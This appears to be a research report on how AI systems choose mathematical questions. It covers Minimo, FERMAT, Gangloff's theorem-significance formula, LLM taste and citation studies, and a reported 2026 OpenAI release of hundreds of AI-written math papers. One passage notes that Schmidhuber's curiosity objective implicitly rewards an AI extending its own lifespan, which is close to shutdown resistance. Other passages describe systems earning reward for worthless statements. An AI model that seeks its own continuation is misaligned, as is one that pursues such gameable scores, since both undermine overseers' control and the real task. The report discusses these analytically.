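Evolution made a large difference, but EvoAbstract's library of reusable pieces may not have. FunSearch did better than EvoAbstract in two of the three settings, and EvoAbstract's lead in the third was small compared with the variation between its four runs, which had a standard deviation of 10.5. EvoAbstract tended to improve faster at first and then level off. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that the library locked it into familiar patterns.

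A preference for concepts built in few steps nearly doubled the random score on basic arithmetic, probably because the list came from an introductory book, whose concepts tend to be simple. The same preference might do badly in advanced research in a mature field.

The evolved programs use features already in the graph. One piece compares a concept's examples with its non-examples, another measures how unusual the concept is, and a third measures the variety of actions that produced it. Guided by programs like these, FERMAT went from basic arithmetic to powers and primes.

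Some of them also rated equality so highly that FERMAT produced many redundant or empty statements about it. By the time FERMAT found primes, the graph was often so large that the system rarely did anything useful with them. FERMAT also had trouble finding the listed conjectures. In the field with 27 elements, it discovered the operation of adding an element to itself three times, but not the conjecture that this sum is always zero, which means that the field has characteristic 3.

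### Worthless questions that score well

Minimo's criterion favours statements that the prover can only just prove. The group-theory conjecture shows that a statement can be hard for the prover only because the prover is weak. A long sum in an arithmetic with no shortcuts would also score well until the prover learned to add.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has proposed a different criterion, which rewards learning rather than difficulty. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he suggests that data are interesting to an observer while the observer is learning to describe them in fewer bits:

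reward = bits needed by the old compressor − bits needed by the improved one

Both compressors have to describe the same data. If a sequence takes 1,000 bits before the observer finds a pattern and 400 after, the reward is 600. Once the observer has fully learned the pattern, the reward falls to zero and the sequence becomes boring, even if it is beautiful. Random noise earns nothing because nobody can learn to compress it, and a dark room earns nothing because the observer can already predict it. Schmidhuber's 1990 version rewarded prediction errors, so it could keep watching noise forever, since noise always produces errors.

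Compression progress deals with noise but not with pointless patterns. Take this sequence:

1, 38, 27, 33, 94, …

Each number in the sequence comes from multiplying the previous one by 27, adding 11, and taking the remainder after division by 101. The first hundred terms look irregular and take about 700 bits to store one by one. Storing the rule takes far fewer, so discovering it earns a good reward. A system could then move on to another arbitrary rule of a kind it hasn't learned, and keep earning rewards without finding anything a mathematician would want to know.

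Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-author put more weight on what a theorem does for the rest of mathematics. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, suggest that a good body of theorems is short but close to many provable statements. One could measure the second part as follows:

reach(T) = number of provable statements derivable from the theorems in T in at most k steps

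A new theorem is useful if adding it to T increases this reach a lot relative to the theorem's length. Suppose one theorem takes 20 bits and brings 300 more statements within five steps. A variant that takes 35 bits and brings in the same 300 is less useful. Joining many theorems with "and" gains nothing, because the resulting statement is about as long as the separate ones combined.

This would count against Minimo's identity about e, which hardly helps to prove anything else. But the result depends heavily on which provable statements count. The disguised version of 1 + 1 = 2 earlier in this report contained the factor −2ζ(0), which equals 1. A lemma that multiplying by −2ζ(0) changes nothing would make an enormous number of such identities easier to prove, and almost all of them are worthless. To prevent this, someone would have to give more weight to the statements that matter, and deciding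 which ones matter was the original problem.

Bengio and Whitammer also suggest looking for theorems whose truth the system finds hard to predict. If it gives a statement a 50% chance of being true, learning the answer provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can provide. But learning whether the 10^30th digit of π is even would also provide one bit. They acknowledge that their main criterion takes too much computation to calculate directly, and suggest approximating it by how, and how often, other proofs use a theorem.

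Aksenov and colleagues show that a simpler compression score can easily favor theorems of little interest. One of their measures divides the length of a proof by the length of its statement. A deep theorem with a short statement and a long proof scores well, but so do statements of the form "this system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols". A few symbols can describe an enormous k, and any proof must be at least roughly the square root of k in length. Changing k gives an endless family of high-scoring theorems that hardly anybody would care about individually.

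Another of their measures divides an entry's length after expanding every definition by its original length. In Mathlib, the entry stating that zero is infinitesimal has 8 tokens but expands to about 3.6 × 10^31 symbols, a ratio of about 4.5 × 10^30. Aksenov and colleagues also suggest scoring entries higher when other valuable entries depend on them, much as Google's PageRank ranks pages higher when important pages link to them.

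### Where the outcome enters

Outcomes could affect any of these systems through the objective its designers train it towards, the score that training produces, or the act of choosing, but only the last would make the system a planner.

Minimo's training objective depends on the outcome of a proof search, including whether it finds a proof and how hard that proof was. Training turns those results into probabilities for each symbol Minimo might write next. To generate a conjecture, Minimo samples from these probabilities without working out what a proof would lead to. It does look ahead later, when it searches for a proof of the conjecture it has chosen.

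FERMAT's training objective counts rediscoveries from the book, but the evolved program refers only to the graph. The program would therefore fail a devaluation test, because if somebody removed primes and everything about them from the list of rediscoveries that count, it would still rate primes as highly as before until somebody ran the evolution again.

Schmidhuber's proposal comes closer to planning, because the chooser tries to maximise its expected future reward. An ideal version would consider what it could learn from each action and choose accordingly. He notes that this objective implicitly includes the system's lifespan, and so the possibility of extending it through suitable actions. This is close to the worry about shutdown, but arises from curiosity alone. But the ideal version is impossible to compute, and a practical one could learn stored values instead.

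Minimo and the evolved programs are therefore evidence that a system can learn what to pursue without ranking possible futures, but much weaker evidence that it can do this well. EvoAbstract's best average was about 24 of the 180 entries on an introductory list, and Minimo ended up multiplying by the identity. Someone who thinks that choosing problems very well requires planning could reasonably expect systems without planning to stop at about this level.

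### Whether taste requires control over exploration

According to one argument from 2026, a learner develops taste only by controlling its own exploration before feedback arrives, which suggests that these systems lacked something other than planning. Training mostly strengthens the parts of a network that helped produce rewarded behaviour, so if somebody else chose the question, the learner practises answering questions but not choosing them. Similarly, a child learns something about what is worth trying next by picking, designing and carrying out a science project, rather than by following a finished plan.

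Richard Held and Alan Hein's experiment with kittens offers a parallel. One kitten walked around a chamber while another rode in a gondola that gave it a matching view. Only the kitten that walked learned to coordinate its movements normally with what it saw.

Language models spend most of their training in something like the gondola, predicting text they had no part in choosing. According to this argument, later training can sharpen what they learned but can't easily give them a new outlook. They would therefore do well in mathematics and programming, where steps are easy to check, but lag in research taste. The best taste also sometimes means disagreeing with nearly everybody, as Einstein did when he gave up universal time. The conclusion is that a model needs some control over its learning from the beginning.

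If this is right, it's a separate reason to expect good choosers of questions to be agents, based on how they learn rather than how they make each choice. But the control involved can be modest. Minimo chose its own conjectures from the first round, with no knowledge of the outside world and no way of acting in it.

Minimo also shows that control isn't enough. It had no human text to constrain it, and it still learned to generate longer identities. A defender of the argument could reply that the network was tiny, it trained for only five rounds, and its feedback measured difficulty rather than worth. The argument allows feedback to be noisy and incomplete, but presumably the feedback has to be related to taste.

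Minimo learned much of what it did about conjecturing through hindsight relabelling, which used statements it had proved by accident. Without them, its questions became trivial. These statements came from its own searches, so they fit a loose version of the argument, but they fit less well with the idea that learners develop taste by deciding what to pursue and seeing how it turns out.

FERMAT gives the argument some support. On basic arithmetic, the best of 64 programs that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any results scored 9.45, while the evolved programs scored more than 22, so trying programs out and building on the successful ones clearly helped. But the language model that wrote the evolved programs had learned passively from text and did not change during the process. According to the argument, such a model should have little taste of its own, yet it wrote programs that scored well at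 choosing concepts. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of control and feedback, because the evolutionary method had much more of both.

An experiment modelled on the one with the kittens could separate them. One copy of Minimo would choose its own conjectures. A second copy, starting from different random parameters, would train on the same conjectures, proofs and relabelled statements without choosing any of them. Both would then propose new conjectures, and mathematicians would rate these without knowing which copy wrote each one. If control matters in itself, the first copy's conjectures should be better.

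## Predicting which theorems mathematicians single out

Minimo's reward was based on difficulty, and FERMAT's on rediscovering entries from an introductory book. Gangloff instead studies how mathematicians treat theorems they already have. Mathematicians single out a few of these, and Gangloff tests whether a formula that makes no forecasts can distinguish them from the rest. If it can, it could be possible to match much of mathematicians' judgement without working out where a result will lead.

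### Marked, listed and named theorems

Most of the data come from Mathlib, from which Gangloff keeps 237,115 handwritten theorems. The study uses three records that mathematicians left for other reasons, rather than asking them for ratings. A theorem counts as marked if the documentation at the top of its file includes it among the main results (3,205 theorems). It counts as listed if it is on one of four community-maintained lists, such as Freek Wiedijk's 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum. It counts as named if its comment calls it by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems).

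These labels mostly apply to different theorems. Listed and named theorems overlap the most, but only a tenth of the theorems with either label have both.

For each theorem, Gangloff measures features of the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how hard its wording is for a language model to predict. He also measures features of the proof, including its length relative to the statement, the spread of subfields it draws on, and its dependency height, which is the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on. Other measurements cover later use, such as how many other proofs rely on the theorem. Gangloff ranks each measurement within the theorem's subfield, so a proof counts as long only relative to others in that subfield.

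The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best separate the selected theorems from the others. In a small version with five features, the weights are 0.46 for dependency height, 0.34 for the ratio of proof to statement, 0.30 for hypotheses, 0.16 for the spread of subfields and 0.09 for the length of the statement. A theorem that is one standard deviation above average in dependency height and in the ratio, and average otherwise, scores 0.46 + 0.34 = 0.80. A theorem whose statement is two standard deviations longer than average, and which is otherwise average, scores 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 and ranks below it.

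AUROC measures the quality of such a ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen selected theorem ranks above a randomly chosen unselected one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two selected theorems score 0.9 and 0.3, and three unselected ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the selected theorem scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

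### What the features predict

Gangloff compares the features with a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The model reads a theorem with its name hidden and rates how significant working mathematicians would consider it, on a scale from 0 to 9.

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of proof to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
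| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Statement features | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| All features available once the theorem is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Those features and the language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Together, the features available at the time of proof predict which theorems mathematicians single out better than any one measure does, and better than the language model given only the statement. Adding data on later use brings no detectable improvement (the three figures change by +0.000, +0.003 and −0.001). So a program could make these predictions before anyone had used the theorem.

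These predictions are still far from accurate enough to choose theorems. With an AUROC of 0.783, a main result would rank, on average, below about 2,170 of the 10,000 unselected theorems in a subfield of that size.

When Gangloff also showed the language model the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, the model did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and 0.045 better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes this lead to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. No measurement of the theorem itself can include that knowledge, so this part of the model's judgement looks like imitation.

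### How far the taste is shared

One set of weights works almost as well for all three labels as separate weights do. For marked theorems, the shared weights score 0.758 and separate weights score 0.783, while guessing would score 0.5. The shared weights therefore keep 91% of the improvement over guessing (0.258 out of 0.283). They keep 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named theorems.

Giving each subfield, such as algebra or probability, its own weights did not improve the predictions. Individual authors' tastes do differ measurably, though the differences are small compared with what mathematicians share. Gangloff looked at which results 500 prolific authors chose to state in their introductions, split each author's papers into two halves, and estimated from each half how the author's weights differed from the common ones. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04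 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field.

The Mathlib weights also worked in libraries that other communities wrote for two other proof checkers, Metamath and HOL Light. On Metamath's version of the 100 theorems, the Mathlib weights scored 0.769, close to the 0.778 scored by weights fitted to that library. They failed on Metamath results with names such as "commutative law", which they ranked below ordinary theorems. These are mostly elementary laws, which people presumably name because they refer to them so often.

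### Judging a question before there is a proof

Someone choosing an open question can't use dependency height or the ratio of proof to statement, two of the most informative features, because there is no proof yet to measure. Only the statement features remain, and these still reach about 0.8 on listed and named theorems.

That figure probably overstates how useful the statement features are as a guide to research. Gangloff repeated the study on 20,144 papers from the preprint server arXiv, comparing the results that authors stated in their introductions with the other theorems and propositions in the same papers. Here the statement features scored 0.529, barely better than guessing. The language model, which also saw only the statement, scored 0.669. This comparison is harder than the one in Mathlib, where the alternatives included every small lemma in a subfield, but it is closer to the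 choice a mathematician faces between serious questions.

The formula leaves out whether a theorem settles a long-open problem, which is partly why mathematicians value a theorem. Gangloff suggests recording whether a result settles a known problem and when somebody first posed the problem. A chooser could look this up before the result is proved and without forecasting anything, although it would be relying on whoever posed the problem.

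Predicting which theorems mathematicians single out also avoids most of what makes choosing a problem hard. The formula doesn't account for the chance of finding a proof, the effort involved, or the need to give up one question to pursue another. It ranks only theorems that somebody already thought worth proving and adding to a library.

### Predicting later selections

Many of the labels date from long after the theorems were proved, so a model's predictions might reflect a result's fame instead of its interest. Gangloff therefore trained the formula on the lists from four dates between January 2024 and July 2025, and used it to predict which unlisted theorems the curators would add later. It scored between 0.80 and 0.85, and the language model did somewhat better. But many of the additions were classics such as Roth's theorem, which had been famous for decades before anyone formalised them,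 so the test mostly measures how well a model predicts what curators will get round to adding.

Citations provide a test closer to research. For 4,244 of the arXiv papers, later authors cited some results by number and not others. The features predicted which results they cited with an AUROC of 0.569, and the language model with 0.591. Predictions based on what the original authors called a theorem and what they put in the introduction did better, at 0.625.

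Neither method seems to depend on memorizing particular papers. Both predicted the contents of introductions better on 1,418 papers posted after the language models were released than on the older papers. Gangloff attributes the difference to the older files being incomplete.

### Definitions and close variants

The formula does much worse on definitions. Mathlib's documentation also lists main definitions, and the features available when somebody writes a definition score only 0.609 on these, compared with 0.677 for later use and 0.549 for the language model. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible. Knowing a definition's form as well as its current use also gave almost no help in predicting how much people would use it later.

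Choosing definitions is part of choosing what mathematics to do, so representing consequences might be most valuable here. But Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep a new definition provisionally, try proving things with it and judge it by the results. Such a program would be learning a stored value, which takes time and computation but no foresight.

Another test measured whether the formula could identify the exact version of a theorem that mathematicians chose. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of 1,467 selected results, and only variants with machine-checked proofs were kept. The formula did well at first, but it relied mostly on how predictable each statement was from the preceding text in the file, which someone had written to lead up to the real theorem. When it no longer used that text, the formula ranked the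 real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing.

Even that small success came from learning how the language model wrote variants. When Gangloff left special cases out of the training, the formula ranked the special case above the real theorem 84% of the time. Gangloff suggests choosing among variants by comparing them, for instance by what each one allows the program to prove, which would be outcome-directed choice among a narrow set of options.

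### Whether the mathematicians were thinking ahead

The formula doesn't take future outcomes into account, but the people whose choices it predicts may have. An author may put a theorem in the introduction because they expect others will want to use it. In that case, the formula's predictions would reproduce the results of planning.

Mathlib gives some evidence against this, because counting how often a theorem is later used doesn't improve the predictions. If contributors had marked the theorems they expected others to build on, and had been good at it, the count should have helped. However, use within a library is a poor measure of what mathematicians hope for from a theorem. A small lemma about rearranging sums may appear in hundreds of proofs, while a main result often ends a line of work and matters to people who never open the library.

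The citation data weakly support the opposite conclusion. Authors' choices predict what later papers cite, and similar features predict both the choices and the citations. Authors may have foreseen what others would need, but many readers look only at the introduction, so they may also cite what they find there.

The people who chose the listed theorems, and many of the named ones, hardly needed foresight because they could see, sometimes centuries later, which results had mattered. A formula trained on their choices has therefore learned from known outcomes, which fits the earlier idea that taste is a record of past consequences.

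Gangloff notes that the labels don't record anyone's reasons. Names and citations also depend on who proved a theorem first and how well known that person is, and a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach. The study shows that simple measurements can reproduce much of the mathematicians' sorting, but it doesn't show what reasoning led to it.

### People and models rating contest problems

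Mishra and colleagues directly asked crowdsourced participants and 12 language models to rate 18 items, mostly school contest problems and variants of them, from 0 to 100. The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in the average human ratings. Ratings from a random half of the participants accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's ratings, so the best models predicted the average human ratings about as well as other people's ratings did.

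The models matched the spread of opinion less well. Mishra and colleagues measured how far one set of ratings would have to move, on average, to become another. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points. The closest model, the small Mistral 7B Instruct, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and OpenAI's o3 was 21.9. Pooling four models reduced the distance to 9.1, about the same as between the two halves of the human group.

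The models also seem to arrive at their ratings differently than people do. Difficulty explained at least 90% of the variation in the reasoning models' interest ratings, about twice as much as it explained in people's ratings. Treating hard problems as interesting can work in a contest, but rewarding difficulty left Minimo with long, pointless identities.

In a separate survey, 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much various factors, such as a simple and elegant statement, make a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale, whereas most models gave only one or two different answers to each question, even when asked 50 times.

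Language models were poor at predicting how engaging people would find problems written by language models, which is the most worrying result for a system that would choose among its own questions. People found many of these problems engaging, with average ratings around 60, but the model that agreed best with them accounted for only about 11% of the variation in their ratings, and even that could have been chance. Mishra and colleagues found that these problems differed systematically in content from human-written ones, so a model's judgement may not carry over to problems it writes itself.

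### Generating major conjectures

Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, rely on this kind of self-assessment for a much more ambitious goal, finding conjectures whose proof would reorganise a whole area of mathematics. They first look for areas with three present features: stable numerical patterns, partial results and a clearly stated obstacle. GPT Pro, an OpenAI model, then writes candidate conjectures.

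In the next stage, the same model family scores each candidate out of ten for how fundamental it is, how new it is and how significant a proof would be. Unlike anything in Gangloff's formula, the third score is explicitly about consequences. But a model can write a plausible paragraph about consequences by imitating how mathematicians praise conjectures, so its score doesn't show that it has worked out what would follow from a proof.

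Finally, a script turns each candidate into a statement for Lean, the proof checker that Mathlib uses. All 20 passed the syntax check. Neither Lean's library search nor a simple automatic prover could find a proof of any of them. Wong and colleagues count these failures as signs of novelty and depth.

These checks establish very little. The Lean version of the candidate with the highest total score states that any object in a certain labelled class, with certain labelled properties, also has another labelled property. The labels are used in place of mathematical definitions, so Lean has no content from which to build a proof, and its failure to find one is not evidence of depth. Two of the 20 candidates passed every formal check even though their titles, "Multi Direction Candidate Screening Draft" and "Three Direction Conjecture List", sound more like working notes than conjectures.

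The model's own scores did better here, since it gave both 2 out of 10 throughout. Specialists could test whether the high scores mean anything by rating the candidates without seeing the scores.

### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which of two real papers had been cited more. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one had received significantly more citations. The model read the titles and abstracts, wrote out some reasoning and picked one paper. It was rewarded whenever it picked the more cited one.

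The best version chose correctly in 82.7% of all test pairs and 89.7% of the mathematics pairs. An answer counted only if it stayed the same when the two papers swapped places. Before training, the model scored 79.9% on mathematics. The trained version did about as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. A version trained only on computer science also improved on mathematics, to 83.3%, so some signs of a well-cited paper seem to be common to both fields.

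Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge of this kind to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. Each idea's reward was the proportion of rival ideas that the judge rated below it. Three other language models rated the trained model's ideas above the original model's 81.5% of the time. Nobody has carried out the ideas, so this figure measures only how promising language models judge them to be.

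As with FERMAT, outcomes influenced the second model through its training, so it could follow the patterns it had learned without evaluating what its own idea would lead to.

Citations may also be the wrong thing to predict. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had 110 research group leaders rate, from 1 to 5, their interest in 4,451 machine-written ideas for collaborations. Ideas combining two concepts that a separate model predicted would attract many citations together averaged 2.35, while ideas built on random pairs averaged 2.45. The difference is small and could be chance, but ideas built on heavily cited concepts also tended to have higher predicted citations and lower ratings.

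Interest ratings were only moderately predictable. GPT-4o, without training on the ratings, identified the ideas rated 4 or 5 with an AUROC of 0.67. A small network trained on the ratings, using only data about the concepts, not the text, reached 0.63. Gu and Krenn also point out that finding an idea interesting means thinking it deserves more attention, which is a much weaker commitment than deciding to spend a year on it.

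### Learning from experts and journals

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn the preferences of individual scientists. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of research proposals, and the system then predicted their choices on ten more. It scored proposals on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and adjusted the weights and some extra rules for each person. It scored 0.693, where 1 would mean predicting every choice correctly with the proposals in either order. A language model given just the 15 comparisons in its prompt scored 0.479.

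Most of this came from preferences the researchers shared, because the system scored 0.680 before it learned anything about the individuals. Still, two researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so no single ranking can match both sets of choices.

Their training method deliberately uses later outcomes to improve how proposals are judged before those outcomes are known. A teacher model is given what happened after each proposal, including results, citations and follow-up work, and uses it to correct the scoring rules. A screening step removes any rule that gives away an outcome. In use, the system is given only the proposal. In a test with a smaller model, hindsight raised agreement with reference preferences from 0.533 to 0.667. However, the reference preferences came from language models that had been given the same later evidence, so the test shows that the method can transfer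 hindsight but doesn't establish that the resulting judgements are right.

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing, then trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each one. In management research, the best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, and 11 leading language models without this training averaged 31.1%.

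Models trained to give the answer directly scored between 55.0% and 59.2%, while a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step scored 40.3%. This suggests that the judgement is closer to recognising a pattern than to working something out. But the result is limited evidence about planning, because the two training methods differed in other ways and guessing where an article appeared doesn't require working out what the research would make possible.

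Gong and colleagues also trained a model on articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent articles. Its smaller training set may explain part of the gap, but it also predicted the top tier about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues think it had learned the standards of a period when competition for the best journals was weaker. Telling the model that standards had risen, without retraining it, would have been a kind of devaluation test.

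## OpenAI's 2026 mathematics release: solving questions that others chose

Models that predict citations or journal tiers judge research without doing any. By contrast, the research OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 contains major results that a model produced on questions others had given it.

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

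Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. Four days after the release, 42% had a complete Lean proof. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

One result concerned matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n takes about 8 times as many steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and others gradually lowered the exponent to about 2.37, which reduced the factor of 8 to about 5.2. OpenAI's model lowered the exponent to 9/4, which reduced the factor to about 4.8. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that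 many researchers had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2.

### Who chose the 4,000 problems

OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain who drew up the list of problems, what rule they used, or how the company decided which results to release. The model attempted the problems during testing, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). A problem can be a good test of what the model can do without being one whose answer mathematicians most need.

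The problems were open, so somebody must already have thought them worth posing. Anyone can now find such problems in bulk. Bespoke Labs' *conjecturebench 15k open math problems for you to solve* introduces a catalogue of 14,865. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a much smaller and more selective list. In it, the mathematician Thomas Bloom comments that every problem on the list interests at least some mathematicians, which he thinks is the best one can hope for because tastes differ so widely, even among the list's editors. A model working through a list like this benefits from the editors' taste and doesn't need its own.

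Somebody also had to choose how much effort each problem deserved. One of the manuscripts, at 199 pages, proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic proved in November, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI said that the 7/8 result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI had earlier used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing on the Navier–Stokes problem.

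### When an attempt costs less than a judgement

The yield was 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%, and about 234, or 6%, counting only full solutions. In August, OpenAI had released solutions to ten other problems. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *OpenAI, updated*, repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, a yield of 2%. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from another OpenAI announcement. These figures depend on how hard the problems were as well as on the model, so they don't measure progress by themselves.

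Leech and colleagues put the cost of an average result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts, including failures, cost $500, the total would be $2 million, or about $5,400 per result. Failures may cost more than successes, since a run that finds a proof can stop early. In August, OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). That figure excluded failed attempts, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out at the time.

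Even so, these attempts take so little effort that they change how problems are chosen. In the earlier example with problems A, B and C, each attempt took 1 unit of effort. If each takes 0.01 instead, the expected net values become 1.19, 2.99 and 1.49. All three are worth attempting, and together they take 0.03 units, so nobody has to rank them.

Attempts that use few resources also hide the difference between a planner and the other choosers. Even after the counterexample that made the planner abandon B, an attempt on B would now be worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.01 = 0.29, so a planner would try B both before and after the news. A devaluation test would be informative only if the experimenter limited the budget so that trying one question meant giving up another.

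Judging problems in advance also costs money. Suppose an expert charges $100 to assess each of the 4,000 problems and picks 2,000 that include 90% of those the model can solve. The model then produces 335 results instead of 372.

| Cost of one attempt | Trying all 4,000 | Assessing all, then trying 2,000 | Saved by assessing | Saved per result lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $200,000 | $500,000 | −$300,000 | none |
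| $500 | $2 million | $1.4 million | $600,000 | $16,000 |
| $500,000 | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $27 million |

At $50 an attempt, the expert costs more than the attempts they save. At $500, the expert is worth hiring only if an average result is worth less than about $16,000. At $500,000, that threshold rises to about $27 million. The expert's taste is the same in each row, but its value depends on the price of an attempt. Nobody would treat 4,000 problems as OpenAI treated Navier–Stokes, because at $2 million each, the attempts would cost $8 billion.

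### What trying everything can't supply

A list contains only questions that somebody has already asked, but people ask new ones quite quickly. The newsletter dlscience (2026) introduced a dataset of 890 conjectures from papers posted between 2 February and 17 March 2026, or about 20 a day. Attempting all of them as they appeared, at $500 each, would cost about $10,000 a day, which a large AI company could easily afford.

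But people wrote those conjectures and thought them worth stating. Trying everything works only after someone or something has narrowed the unlimited possible statements to a manageable list.

Definitions are harder to handle this way, because they aren't true or false. A model can propose a new kind of object, and Lean can check that the definition makes sense, but a proof can't show whether the object was worth defining. Gangloff's formula did fairly well at picking out important theorems but much worse with definitions.

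With so many answers, people also have to choose which ones to read. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), posted the day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. If a specialist needed two weeks for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 28 years. Many specialists can share that work, but each still has to decide where to start. Aaronson lists the results he expects to follow most closely.

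Aaronson argues that if mathematicians understood the ideas, they could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results yet. On this view, much of an answer's value depends on whether people study it, so choosing what to read partly replaces choosing what to prove. AI models could do some of the reading too, and Aaronson mentions that we could leave both the understanding and the applications to them.

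OpenAI has since announced funding for workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI, which requires somebody to decide which results are major. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that later in October the company gave three further results, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, to expert "shepherds" to complete.

Some mathematicians object to trying everything. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, writing "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", a statement that many people mocked. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had consulted about how to publish the results, asked developers to stop testing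 advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI replied that such tests help it develop tools for mathematics faster.

The mocked sentence has a serious argument behind it. If Rav was right that new methods come from the struggle to find proofs, an open problem is valuable partly because it is open, and a company that solves it with little effort may use up some of that value. A careful planner would then leave some questions alone, at least for a while. The cost model above leaves this out, because it includes only the attempts and the assessments. But a machine's proof can also contain new methods. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working towards one of the results, found its proof almost unreadable but thought people could learn a lot from it.

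### Choices inside a proof

Moshkovitz's example also supports an objection to the idea that the model only answered questions. Someone who agrees with Gowers that proving and choosing are closely tied could say that the model chose every intermediate step toward the final theorem, even though OpenAI chose the theorem itself.

The result is the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives, so probably no fast algorithm can do it. Proofs in this area often use codes, which turn a short message into a longer string so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Researchers already had several codes to choose from, and Moshkovitz thought one of these, the half-space code, might lead to a more natural proof. The model invented what she calls "a completely new bizarre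 code" with a recursive construction.

Unless the prompt suggested the code, the model made up a new definition and chose it over the existing ones. This qualifies the earlier point about definitions. A definition on its own has no test, but one used in a proof is tested by whether the rest of the proof works with it.

Another result in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The obvious way to extend that result to fractions was to describe the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof does not use such a formula and relies on two other new results from the same release.

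It isn't clear whether the model chose those two results as steps or OpenAI had set them as separate problems. One is a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1990s. So even an intermediate question can be one that others have already posed, in which case the skill is in recognizing that answering it would help solve the larger problem.

The model can't have found its intermediate steps just by trying everything. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result used between 1 and 20 million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. If exploring one candidate lemma takes 20,000 tokens, that is enough for 50 to 1,000 candidates. The earlier example had 100 million paths with only eight steps. The model must have ignored nearly all the unpromising paths, at least on the problems it solved.

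That looks like the "nose" that Gowers had found lacking in ChatGPT 5.6 Pro two months earlier. But it is less clear how well the model recognised failure. On more than 3,600 problems it produced no result that OpenAI released, and the number of released results alone doesn't show whether the model gave up for good reasons or spent the whole run on a bad idea.

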